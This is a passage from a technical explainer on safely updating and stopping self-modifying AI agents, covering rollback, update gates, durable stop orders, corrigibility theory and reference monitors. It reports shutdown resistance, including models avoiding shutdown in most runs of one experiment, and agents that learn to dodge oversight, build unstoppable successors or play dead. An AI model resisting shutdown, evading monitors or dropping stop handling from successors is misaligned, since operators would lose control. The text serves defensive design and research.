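where *s* is the original state, *m*(*s*) is the state after the change, *w*(*s*) is the information saved beforehand, and *u* is the undo program. The symbol ≃ means that the two states are the same in every respect that matters, ignoring details such as file timestamps. Sah and colleagues test this from many different starting states.

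In one experiment, a model wrote changes to an agent's harness for 600 tasks, along with a program to undo each change. The change did what the task required in 478 cases. The undo program worked reliably in 281 of those and failed in the other 197, or 41%. A gate that tested only whether a change was useful would have let all 197 through.

Many of these failures occurred because the basic language for writing undo programs could restore only settings, prompts, tools and routing. A richer language could also restore files, event listeners, network sockets and the order of processing steps. Sah and colleagues asked the model gpt-oss-120b to repair the 197 failures, with up to four attempts at each. They also ran a fixed program that had access to information hidden from the model.

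| Who wrote the undo program | Basic language | Richer language |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program with privileged information | 48 of 197 | 191 of 197 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |

More detailed feedback about what had gone wrong raised the model's result from 0 to 38 with the basic language, but lowered it from 180 to 167 with the richer one. The richer language also helped in a smaller test with another model, Qwen3.8-27B. On failures that required that language, the success rate rose by 37.5 percentage points, compared with 99.3 points for gpt-oss-120b.

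Restoring a saved copy, where possible, worked more often than EvoUndo's programs. In a separate test, Sah and colleagues undid one change while keeping later ones. When the later changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring a saved copy of the affected part worked in all 300 cases, and EvoUndo's programs worked in 243. When they affected the same part, restoring a copy worked in 159 cases and EvoUndo's programs in 131.

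A harness should therefore save a copy of whatever an update will change, and rely on a custom undo program only when it can't save one. Even restoring a copy failed in almost half the cases where later changes overlapped, so it is best to finish the trial of one update before starting the next.

### What rollback can't undo

EvoUndo doesn't model outside services, and like any rollback, it can't undo a payment that version 2 has already sent. This is a good reason to limit what a new version can do during the trial.

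The supervisor should restore the old code, prompts and settings but keep the current log and obligation records, converting their format if necessary. If it restored the old records too, version 1 could repeat version 2's payments and would lose any bills that version 2 had accepted.

### Proving that a change is an improvement

Tests cover only the cases someone chose. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

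The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code and what it knows about its environment. A utility function gives a numerical value to its expected future success. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of keeping the current code.

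When the machine finds a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the proof applies to a particular moment, so the machine has to validate the proof before that moment passes.

An agent that keeps its current code can continue searching for other rewrites. The proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the current code therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for any other rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal.

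This guarantee is stronger than any that a test can give, but it assumes the axioms are consistent, and it applies to the real world only if they describe it correctly. For the invoice agent, the axioms would have to cover the behaviour of suppliers, the manager and the language model. The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, however useful. Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so unlimited computing power wouldn't remove this restriction.

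A proof also protects only what the utility function includes. Schmidhuber points out that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its own proof searcher. An invoice agent whose utility depended only on paying bills promptly might be able to prove that it should stop asking for approval.

### A statistical guarantee

MOSS asks for the user's approval before deploying an update and rolls back if the new version fails its health checks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom also worked on MOSS, note that an update can be approved and pass the health checks but still do worse on tasks that used to go well. Their paper, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, offers a guarantee based on tests, with a small chance of error.

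Their condition compares the gain on failed tasks with the possible loss on the others. Let *Z* be the fraction of tasks on which the current version fails. Let *L* be *Z* times the average improvement on those tasks, and let *D* be the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks that used to succeed. Then

overall gain ≥ *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

This bound treats every change on the successful tasks as a loss. Suppose the invoice agent fails on 20% of its tasks and version 2 raises the average score on those by 0.30, so *L* is 0.06. If *D* is 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. If *D* is 0.10, the lower bound is −0.02, and version 2 might be worse overall.

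A gate can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks. Cai and colleagues' rule therefore sets a minimum for the estimated *L* and a maximum for the estimated *D*, and requires a lower bound that stays positive after allowing for estimation error. If the sampling assumptions hold, the probability of adopting a version that isn't an improvement is at most a known value *β*.

The chances of error add up over successive updates, as do the gains. Hope made 1,085 updates. To keep the total chance of error below 5% over that many, *β* would have to be about 1 in 22,000 for each update.

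Such a strict gate rejects many good changes. In one illustration using data-science problems, a model produced 288 changes to its harness. Later tests suggested that about a third of them met the target, but the gate approved only two.

Improvements also get harder to confirm as the agent gets better. The rule counts the full permitted change on successful tasks as a loss, so it can't approve anything once the agent is close enough to a perfect score. Cai and colleagues offer another rule, based on each new version's measured losses, which can approve improvements beyond that point. But in the worst case, halving the remaining distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test runs.

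The guarantee covers average performance, so a new version can meet it even after losing a rule that rarely applies. If one task in a thousand involves a payment above $500 and version 2 gets every such task wrong, *D* rises by only about 0.001, which is small compared with the 0.05 a gate might allow. Cai and colleagues discuss protecting particular groups of tasks, which would require a separate estimate for each group.

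A company can add tests of the agent's commitments that an update has to pass regardless of its average score. One test could give version 2 an unapproved bill for $1,800 and check that it asks the manager. Another could give it two separate bills for $240 and check that it pays both. If version 2 fails either test, the gate should reject it.

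## How a stop order outlasts restarts and successors

An update gate can block a bad version before it runs, but an operator also has to be able to stop a version that passed. A supervisor can undo that stop because its normal job is to restart workers that fail. If an operator kills a `permanent` Erlang worker directly, the supervisor treats the exit as a failure and starts the worker again. Stopping the worker through the supervisor works better, but the order lasts only until the supervisor itself restarts and goes back to its original list of workers. Similarly, `systemctl stop` stops a Linux service, but a service set to start at boot comes back when the machine reboots.

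The supervisor therefore needs a durable record of the state the operator wants, separate from the state it observes. When no agent is running, the supervisor starts one if the recorded state is "running" and does nothing if it is "stopped".

For the invoice agent, the record should contain the order's number, who gave it and when, what it covers, and whether it is still in force. It has to name the agent's role, as an obligation record does, so that it also binds version 2. The supervisor should carry out the order in this sequence:

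1. It writes the order to durable storage.
2. It tells the payment gateway to reject the agent's requests.
3. It kills the agent's processes.
4. It confirms to the operator that the agent has stopped.

The supervisor records the stop order before killing the agent, for the same reason that a database uses a write-ahead log. If it killed the agent first and crashed before recording the order, its replacement would find a dead agent and no order, and would start the agent again. If the order is recorded first, the replacement finds it and kills any agent that is still running.

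### Where a stop order can get lost

Suppose the operator stops the invoice agent on Wednesday, around the time it installs version 2. The danger depends on exactly when the order arrives:

| When the order arrives | How the agent could come back | What the supervisor records | Check before the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a checkpoint | Recovery restores an older checkpoint that says "running" | The order, in a store that no checkpoint or rollback overwrites | The supervisor reads the order after restoring the state and before starting a process |
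| During the drain | The planned restart goes ahead when the drain ends | The order, and the planned restart as cancelled | The supervisor confirms that nobody has cancelled the restart |
| Between the old process and the new | The kill command finds no process, and version 2 starts a second later | The order, even though nothing is running | The supervisor checks for an order in the same step that starts version 2 |
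| After version 2 starts | The stop looks like a failed update, so a rollback starts version 1 | The order, covering every version | The rollback procedure reads the order before starting version 1 |

OpenClaw's gateway rejects new messages while it drains, so it could reject a stop order sent as an ordinary message. An emergency stop needs its own channel and should end the drain immediately.

Before starting version 2, the supervisor might check for a stop order, find none, and pause. If the operator's order arrives during that pause, the supervisor will start version 2 anyway. An Erlang supervisor avoids this by handling one event at a time, but only if the order goes through it. With other supervisors, the payment gateway should check again for a stop order and give version 2 a fencing token only if none is in force.

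With Erlang's provisional releases, rebooting to stop an unconfirmed version starts the previous one. That is the right response to a faulty update, but not when the operator wants no agent running.

A command to lift a stop order should name that order, so that any other stop order stays in force. If one operator lifts order 6 just as another issues order 7, a plain "resume" command may cancel both. If the supervisor can't read the record, it should assume that the agent is stopped. An outage in the record store then delays payments, which is usually better than letting a stopped agent make them.

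### Scheduled jobs, helpers and payments in flight

Killing the agent does not cancel its scheduled jobs. OpenClaw keeps scheduled jobs in a database, and a timer that starts a fresh process for each one would bypass the stop order, so the supervisor has to check every scheduled start. In Ouroboros, finishing one round of self-modification can schedule the next, and a background loop can open new tasks without a person asking. Ending only the current task would therefore not prevent later ones from starting.

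When the operator lifts the order, the agent should first give a person a list of its overdue obligations, rather than run every missed job at once. The company must still pay the supplier $1,800 on Friday even if the agent is stopped, so the supervisor should also tell the accounts department which obligations are waiting.

Helper agents can outlive the agent that started them, especially on other machines. Uwejan and Dogdu found supervisors that left their children running when the supervisors were forcibly stopped. The supervisor should record each helper before starting it, because a crash after an unrecorded start could leave a helper that nobody knows about. Each helper's access should also depend on a lease that expires unless the supervisor renews it, so that the helper loses access even if the kill command never arrives. Ouroboros allows helpers to start further helpers, to a depth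 of two by default and up to 500 if the owner allows it, so the supervisor's record has to include helpers at every level.

The operator can't recall a request that has already reached the bank. If the gateway has sent the $240 payment request but has no confirmation, it should mark the payment as uncertain and look up key K7 later. It shouldn't resend the request while the stop order is in force. Resending under K7 is normally safe, but if the first request never arrived, the second could make a new payment despite the order. If the manager's approval for the $1,800 comes in, the gateway stores it without acting on it.

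An operator can also stop an agent by withholding permission to continue. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a button that works this way. A remote centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to continue, signed with a secret key. If the messages stop arriving, the agent's software treats this as a stop order.

A payment gateway could apply the same rule and accept requests only while the latest permission is valid. If each permission lasted a minute, a stop would take full effect within a minute even if the operator couldn't reach the agent's machine. The stop would outlast a restart, because version 2 would have no permission either. A network failure would also stop the agent, so this suits payments better than work that has to continue through an outage.

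### Ouroboros's panic command

*Ouroboros* describes a stop command, `/panic`, that works without the agent's cooperation, unlike Summer Yue's stop messages, which relied on an agent to obey them. The operator sends it through a private, authenticated channel. The supervisor reads it before the agent's normal message handling and kills the whole process tree. Under the design rules, no agent code, prompt or argument from the agent's constitution may delay the command. Members of the public can't undo a stop just by asking the agent, because their messages can't directly trigger a restart.

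The developers report, "No recorded episode resisted operator shutdown." This is better evidence about the mechanism than about the agent, because the agent doesn't get to respond to the command and could resist only in advance, for instance by starting a process outside the tree. The developers don't say how often anyone used the command.

In one incident, the deletion of nearly all uncommitted code triggered a rescue mechanism before an operator reset the system. The developers conclude that the agent's mechanisms for preserving its work may evolve, but the supervisor must keep the power to halt, replace or roll back the agent. After further changes, a rescue mechanism that restores lost files could also restart a stopped process.

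The published design doesn't specify whether the launcher keeps a record of a `/panic` for its next start. If it keeps none and starts with the machine, a reboot could restart the agent.

### The successor condition

An operator's stop is harder to enforce if the agent has a reason to prevent it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues imagined an agent with a shutdown button. The agent tries to maximise a utility function, and they wanted one that meets five conditions:

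1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. The agent has no incentive to press it or to get someone else to.
4. The agent has an incentive to create sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Condition 4 matters most for an agent that keeps rewriting itself, because each update could remove the shutdown behaviour. If each of Hope's 1,085 updates independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving the behaviour, it would have about a 34% chance of surviving all of them.

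### Utility indifference

One proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as a switch between two utility functions that the agent wants to keep, even if it can modify itself, but doesn't want to press or to protect from being pressed. Holtman writes a version of it using rewards, which score each step the agent takes:

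- before the press, the reward is *R*ₙ
- at the press, the reward is *R*ₛ + (*V*ₙ − *V*ₛ)
- after the press, the reward is *R*ₛ.

Here *R*ₙ rewards normal work and *R*ₛ rewards shutting down. *V*ₙ is the total reward the agent could expect if it continued normally, and *V*ₛ is the total if it shut down. When someone presses the button, the agent therefore expects a future reward of *V*ₛ + (*V*ₙ − *V*ₛ) = *V*ₙ, the same as if nobody had pressed it.

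Suppose the invoice agent expects 100 points from further work and none from shutting down. Without compensation, it would gain from blocking the button even if that meant giving up 99 points of work. With compensation, it expects 100 points either way, so giving up even one point to block the button would leave it worse off.

By the same calculation, the agent has little reason to build the button into version 2. Version 1 expects 100 points whether or not version 2 can receive stop orders. If leaving out the code for stop orders made version 2 slightly faster and therefore worth 101 points, version 1 would leave it out.

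*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a simple game in which an agent can bypass the point where a person could shut it down. If the detour slightly reduces the agent's reward, the agent lets the person stop it. If the agent can gain a little reward by putting the button's parts to another use, it takes the detour. Carey notes that the same incentive leads an agent not to preserve shutdown behaviour in its sub-agents. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent doesn't solve the problem, because its preferences then don't determine what it does.

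### Holtman's design for preserving the button

Holtman argues that this problem comes partly from how earlier work modelled the agent. If the model places the reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman places the function inside the world, where the agent or anything else can change it. The agent judges every possible successor by its current function, including the part that applies after the stop button is pressed.

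Suppose version 1 could build a version 2 that keeps making payments after someone presses the button. Version 1 would score those payments at −20 once the button is pressed, so it expects −20 + (100 − 0) = 80 points from the press onwards, compared with 100 if version 2 shuts down. As long as there is some chance of a press, version 1 prefers a successor that obeys.

Holtman simulated a car factory run by an agent with perfect foresight. The agent gets two points for each petrol car until the public presses a "stop petrol production" button, and loses two points for each one after that. It always gets one point for each electric car. In each step, it can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to change when the button is pressed. With enough lobbying power, an agent without compensation delayed the press for all 25 steps of the simulation. When the agent had compensation, the public pressed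 the button after step 6 at every level of lobbying power shown.

With compensation alone, an agent that could build a second petrol line was indifferent to whether the helper running it would obey a stop signal. Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 points for any state, before the stop button was pressed, in which a shutdown could no longer work acceptably. With this penalty, the agent chose the helper that could be stopped.

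The remaining gaps show what the result assumes:

- **Tampering must cost something.** The agent left the button alone if interfering with it reduced one step's production by 1%. If interfering raised production by 1%, the agent pressed or disabled the button.
- **The world must let the agent keep its reward function.** In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars for removing the compensation. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing the function, it held out until the offer reached about 5,000 cars.
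- **The shutdown reward must cover what helpers do.** A helper that makes only petrol engines doesn't affect a count of finished cars, so neither the compensation nor the penalty ensures that it can be stopped. Holtman relies here on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want helpers they can redirect.

The proof also requires that the outside world react the same way whichever reward function the agent has. Otherwise, the agent has an incentive to build a device that sabotages it after a shutdown, because the compensation includes −*V*ₛ and so rises as the shutdown state gets worse. Holtman offers a more complex design to remove this problem.

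The design can also waste resources, because until someone presses the button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will. In one simulation, it upgraded its petrol line in the last step before the press and never used the upgrade. Even if the invoice agent knew the company would shut it down on Friday, it might sign a year's software contract on Thursday.

For an agent based on a language model, the largest assumption is that it maximises a known reward function. Nobody can insert *V*ₙ − *V*ₛ into a model that has no such function. However, the company can apply Holtman's first requirement directly by making sure that dropping the code that handles stop orders never improves version 2's score at the update gate.

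### Carey's objection to relying on uncertainty

Another approach leaves the agent uncertain about what people want. A stop order is then evidence that the agent's plan is bad, so an agent designed to satisfy people has a reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this can make an agent accept correction without special shutdown code.

Carey objects that the agent may be wrong about how evidence relates to value. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ* points to the human, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the action earns 2 points or loses 50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates 2 + 52*θ* instead. It then expects 2 or 54 points and prefers the risky action to a safe one worth 1, whatever the human tells it.

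The error coincides with *θ* = 1 in 5% of games, with a loss of 50 points each time. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, and since no one can gain more than 2 points from a game, the average result is a loss. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it. If the agent must obey the button, the human can choose the safe action and stop the agent when it goes wrong, for an average gain of 0.9 points. But if the faulty agent can avoid the button, the losses return.

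The game uses invented numbers, so it can't establish how common such errors are. It does show that uncertainty protects people only against errors the agent allows for, whereas a stop button is mainly for errors nobody foresaw. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The agent must also have no incentive to remove it, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it. A supervisor that reads a durable stop order can be such a module, but keeping it outside the agent doesn't ensure that the agent has the right incentives.

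### Nayebi's ordered values

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing its task. The agent adds up its scores on these goals, using weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation.

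An agent with these values asks a person before every action, so the invoice agent would request approval for the $240 payment as well as the $1,800 one. This gives people control only if they actually review the requests. Nayebi points out that an agent can satisfy the shutdown conditions and still do harm if its overseer approves everything.

Nayebi assumes that every successor the agent creates inherits the five goals word for word. This assumption meets condition 4 by definition, but it doesn't show that an agent editing its own code would copy the goals. The company would need something outside the agent, such as the update gate, to enforce the copying.

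Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the goals and in planning. Over *T* rounds, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or causes a lasting side effect is at most

*εC*(1 + *γ*⁻¹ + *γ*⁻² + … + *γ*⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾).

Here *ε* measures the errors, and *C* is smaller when the weights are further apart. The discount factor *γ* is the value of a reward one round from now as a fraction of its value today. If there are no errors, the probability is zero.

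Since *γ* is less than 1, the sum grows quickly with the number of rounds. The proof also requires each safety margin to outweigh everything the agent might gain later. Nayebi states that, even in the best case, adjusting the weights can achieve this only if *γ* is below 1/3, and suggests capping the rewards otherwise.

The definitions in the proof imply an even tighter limit of *γ* < 1/9. Avoiding side effects has the smallest of the four safety weights, so its margin is less than a quarter of their sum. The proof works only if that margin exceeds 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a quantity at least as large as that sum, so 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1/4.

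At *γ* = 1/9, the sum for ten rounds is about 436 million, and it grows as *γ* shrinks. To keep the bound below 1%, *εC* would have to be under about 1 in 44 billion. Even if capping the rewards allowed a *γ* of 0.9, the sum for 100 rounds would be about 339,000. The agent may do far better than this upper bound, but the bound offers almost no assurance for an agent that handles bills all day.

If someone modifies the agent without preserving its values, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. Nayebi proves this by a reduction from the halting problem, much as Baresi and colleagues did for live updates.

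Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi gives a test based on repeated simulations. In the proof, however, an agent counts as safe if its estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so a version that ignored stop orders in 10% of simulations would usually pass. An update gate would need a much stricter threshold and more simulations to support it.

### When a small change preserves shutdown

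A small enough change to an agent may be safe even if nobody can certify every modified agent. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies this question for agents that don't avoid shutdown in one setting and then move to a similar one. Suppose that in the first setting, every agent whose results are within *ε* of the best possible shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar setting, every agent within *ε*/2 of the best possible shuts down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average.

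Gunter and colleagues call one important exception "playing dead". An arbitrarily small change to the setting can create a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave, and an agent that enters it may never truly shut down. For example, an invoice agent may have no running process but still have an active timer. An operator who checks only the list of processes can't distinguish it from an agent that will stay stopped.

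Gunter and colleagues also modelled a language model whose weights stay fixed while its inputs vary slightly. They showed how to limit how much this variation lowers the probability that the model shuts down. A self-update that changes only the harness is a similar case, but an update that drops the instruction to obey stop orders may change the input too much for the limit to be useful.

### Learning from being stopped

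An agent that learns from results may also learn to avoid being stopped. If an operator often steps in when the invoice agent handles large bills, the agent may find that large bills lead to less reward and avoid them, or learn to disable the stop button. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who worked on Erlang) addressed this problem in 2016. They called a learning agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns.

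MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary by the research institute where Soares worked, reports that one common learning method, Q-learning, already has this property. Another, Sarsa, needs a small change. Both estimate the value of an action as

reward now + *γ* × value of the next action.

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose that after reading a large bill, the agent can earn 10 points by paying it, but the operator stops it half the time, and it then earns nothing. With *γ* set to 1, the value of reading the bill is 10 under Q-learning but 5 under Sarsa, because Sarsa's estimate includes the effect of the operator's interruptions. The modified version of Sarsa uses the action the agent would have chosen if nobody had intervened.

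The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action often enough to learn its value, and that an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's action. They don't cover an agent that writes itself notes in ordinary language. After several stops, the invoice agent might record that payments above $1,000 attract the operator's attention, then propose a version 2 that splits them.

An update gate can produce the same effect without any such note if it counts every stopped session as a failure, because it then favours versions that avoid being stopped. Leaving those sessions out is no better, because operators tend to stop an agent when it is doing badly, so the scores would omit the worst results of versions that were often stopped. The gate should score what the agent did before the stop and ignore the stop itself. If the operator has found a fault, a person can add it to the tests as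 a separate case.

### The 2026 reassessment

These proposals address a danger whose size is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines whether it would be difficult to build a capable agent that shuts down on request when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe, and finds that the main arguments that it would be rely on some assumptions their supporters have not defended.

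A common argument is that an agent with almost any goal will avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. A theorem by Elliott Thornley shows more formally that an agent will prevent a shutdown if it prefers what happens when it stays on, assuming, among other things, that it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. But a request can change what an agent prefers to do as well as what it believes. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something it found in the street but prefers to drop it once told to.

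Carey's game is a counterexample to part of this reply, because the agent with the sign error receives the request and still prefers the harmful action. Thorstad accepts that an agent might be badly confused about people's wishes or not care about them, but wants supporters of the argument to show that this is likely. The two positions are compatible, since Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should work even if the agent is faulty, and Thorstad questions how often such a fault would lead to catastrophe.

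Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The strongest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate test on three models, clearer instructions eliminated shutdown avoidance.

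These results are weak evidence about catastrophe, as Thorstad argues, since the task was harmless and the clearest problem was with one model. They matter more for the invoice agent, which could send a payment the operator wanted to prevent by ignoring a single stop order. A rate of 2% is too high if the agent has to stop itself, but it matters much less if a supervisor kills the process.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside condition 4, the requirement that people can still shut the system down as it evolves, so the reassessment doesn't change the status of that condition. An agent might obey every request it receives and still write a new version of itself that can't receive requests.

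Thorstad's other concern is that preventing resistance can make agents less useful. One proposal is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends a game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. If the invoice agent could end its own run early, the same training might make it as likely to finish on Wednesday as on Friday, and the supplier could go unpaid even though no one had ordered a stop.

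## What a supervisor can guarantee when the agent does not cooperate

Nobody can yet prove that an agent based on a language model will always let people stop or correct it. A company therefore needs to know which of its supervisor's guarantees depend on the agent's cooperation. The answer depends on the fault model, which is a statement of the failures that a system has to withstand. Three fault models matter for the invoice agent:

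- The process stops. Version 1 crashes before it pays a bill.
- The process errs at random. It misreads an amount, and the mistake has nothing to do with whether anyone checks the payment.
- The process acts against its supervisor. Its actions tend to defeat the checks on it.

The difference between accidental and deliberate violations already mattered for shared computers in the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) found that most systems gave limited protection against accidental violations of their security controls and almost none against deliberate ones. Anderson saw no need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee, because the defence is the same. An AI agent's motives matter just as little here, whether it acts against its supervisor because of a goal it has learned or because it follows instructions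 in a fraudulent bill.

### Which faults a restart can fix

Erlang supervisors and crash-only programs handle the first fault model well. They also handle random errors that cause a crash or a hang, since these errors may not recur on the next run.

A timeout detects a component that stops responding, but not one that replies promptly with a wrong answer. Engineers call a fault Byzantine if the component may do anything, including sending different answers to different parties. Candea and Fox exclude such faults: "Our proposal does not handle Byzantine failures or data errors". They suggest adding other methods, such as running three copies of a component and comparing their answers.

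If each copy errs independently with probability *p*, at least two of the three err with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%. But the three copies of the invoice agent use the same model and harness, so they may all misread a bill in the same way. If they all act against the supervisor, a majority vote offers no protection.

Error rates are also less informative under the third fault model. Suppose a check catches 99% of random payment errors. If the agent's errors depend on what the check covers, that figure no longer predicts how many will get through. The company has to ask whether any harmful payment could pass, even one that random errors would rarely produce.

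Restarting part of a program can still repair it after a deliberate break-in, even if nobody knows the cause (Fraser 2005, *Software Fault Isolation*), but the failed code must not be able to change the data that survives. In a small experimental program, Fraser modified the instructions that write to memory so that the main code couldn't alter a protected section. The protected data survived restarts, but the program also needed a way to keep it consistent when a restart interrupted an update. If the invoice agent can freely rewrite its obligation records, every restart loads whatever the previous version left there.

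### What the supervisor depends on

A supervisor can run as a separate process and still rely on things that the agent controls. For the invoice agent, the company should check seven of them:

| What the supervisor depends on | Who should be able to write to it | What the company loses if the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's own code | Engineers who maintain it, after a separate review | Every other guarantee in this table |
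| Restart policy | Operators | The limit on how often a failing version restarts |
| Logs of payments and approvals | The payment gateway, which can only add entries | A reliable record of whether the $240 went out and who approved the $1,800 |
| Health signals | A monitor outside the agent | The ability to detect a hang or a failed trial |
| Credentials | The company's finance administrators | The $500 check, because payments no longer have to pass through the gateway |
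| Update channel | The update gate | The assurance that the running version is the one that passed review |
| Stop channel | Authorised operators | The assurance that a stopped agent stays stopped |

For the bank credentials, being able to read them is as dangerous as being able to change them.

Health signals are hard to separate completely from the agent, because some of the best information comes from it. Candea and Fox consider a progress counter inside a component less trustworthy than one outside it, though it can reflect the component's work more accurately. They usually place counters in the databases and messaging systems that the component uses. The supervisor could likewise count the payment requests that reach the gateway and treat the agent's heartbeat as weaker evidence.

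Many current agents lack this kind of separation. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares widely used agents with operating systems, which assume that any running program may be hostile. Of 116 mechanisms in a standard operating system, only 11 existed in the agents in essentially the same form, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. The verdicts on 84 of the 116 rest on analysis of documentation and design. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms on three coding agents and had to change only two verdicts.

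One gap is that an agent typically writes its own log in files that its tools can modify, whereas an operating system's kernel records what a program does. Li and colleagues argue that without an independent log, other defences have no reliable record to check against. They also found that the coding agents accepted a false time if a tool returned it, although a false date written in a note changed none of their decisions. The gateway should therefore use its own clock to decide whether an approval has expired.

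### Reference monitors

Anderson's remedy for deliberate violations was a reference monitor. It compares each program's attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. The system always invokes it.
2. It is tamper-proof.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it thoroughly.

These requirements fit an agent that may update itself but not its supervisor. The payment gateway meets the first requirement if it alone has the bank credentials, because every version's payments must then go through it. A check inside one of the agent's tools doesn't meet it, because version 2 might add a tool without the check.

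To meet the second requirement, tamper-proofing, the gateway and the supervisor should run under accounts that the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. Their settings need the same protection as their code. Anderson considered this requirement self-evident, because nobody can guarantee the integrity of a monitor that a program or person can alter. Li and colleagues assessed current defences against the three requirements and found that rules written in an agent's prompt met none of them.

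The third requirement, that the supervisor be small enough to verify, is the easiest to neglect. Anderson noted that operating systems had grown to more than 100,000 instructions, which made them virtually impossible to validate, and proposed putting the security functions in a small core. A supervisor can also grow as developers add scheduling, retries and reports, and the 24 classes of defect that Uwejan and Dogdu found show how easily such code goes wrong. The company should put the code that reads stop orders, checks versions and holds payments in a separate small program. A language model that judges payments can add a useful check, but nobody can verify in advance how it will judge every case.

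If every action passes through a correct monitor, the agent's actions will comply with the policy regardless of the model, even if the agent is confused or hostile. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves this for a general kind of policy. It treats an agent's history as a sequence of actions *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ. The monitor allows *e*ᵢ only if it complies with the policy, given the actions before it. An empty history complies, and each allowed action keeps the history compliant, so every history that the monitor allows complies.

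The gateway's limit on the total paid per invoice is a policy of this kind, since each decision depends on the earlier payments.

The proof assumes that the monitor receives a correct description of every action before it happens. The guarantee does not cover actions that bypass the monitor or mistakes in the policy. The monitor must also be able to match each approval to its payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks where an action came from, including the model call that produced a message and the approvals behind the action.

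A monitor like this can't make the agent perform required actions, so an uncooperative agent can always break a promise by doing nothing. The supervisor can detect on Friday that the $1,800 is still unpaid, but a person or a simpler program then has to pay the supplier.

### Least privilege

A monitor has less to prevent if the agent starts with few permissions. Least privilege is a security principle from the 1970s under which every program and user has only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs someone has to audit afterwards.

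The invoice agent needs to read bills and orders and to request payments, but it doesn't need the bank credentials or permission to delete log entries. Within the supervisor, the process that restarts the agent doesn't need permission to send payments, and the gateway doesn't need permission to install updates. If each process has only the permissions it needs, a fault in one can't disable every safeguard.

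Updates can multiply permissions by accident. In an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors. If a gate approves each one separately and gives it the old limit, the two can spend 200. Zhu and Wang prevent this with a ledger outside the agents, which enforces the rule

amount already spent + remaining allowances of all active versions ≤ original allowance.

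Suppose the invoice agent has a budget of $10,000 for the month, and version 1 has spent $7,000. Version 2 gets at most $3,000, and if the company runs two copies, they share it. If a single copy spends $1,000 and the company then goes back to version 1's code, that code gets at most $2,000, because restoring old code doesn't restore its earlier budget.

No version can approve itself under these rules, and any additional authority must come from an independent source. Zhu and Wang's prototype returned the expected decision in all 32 test cases with each of two implementations, but it assumes its approval records are authentic without verifying who sent them.

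### Signed updates and old versions

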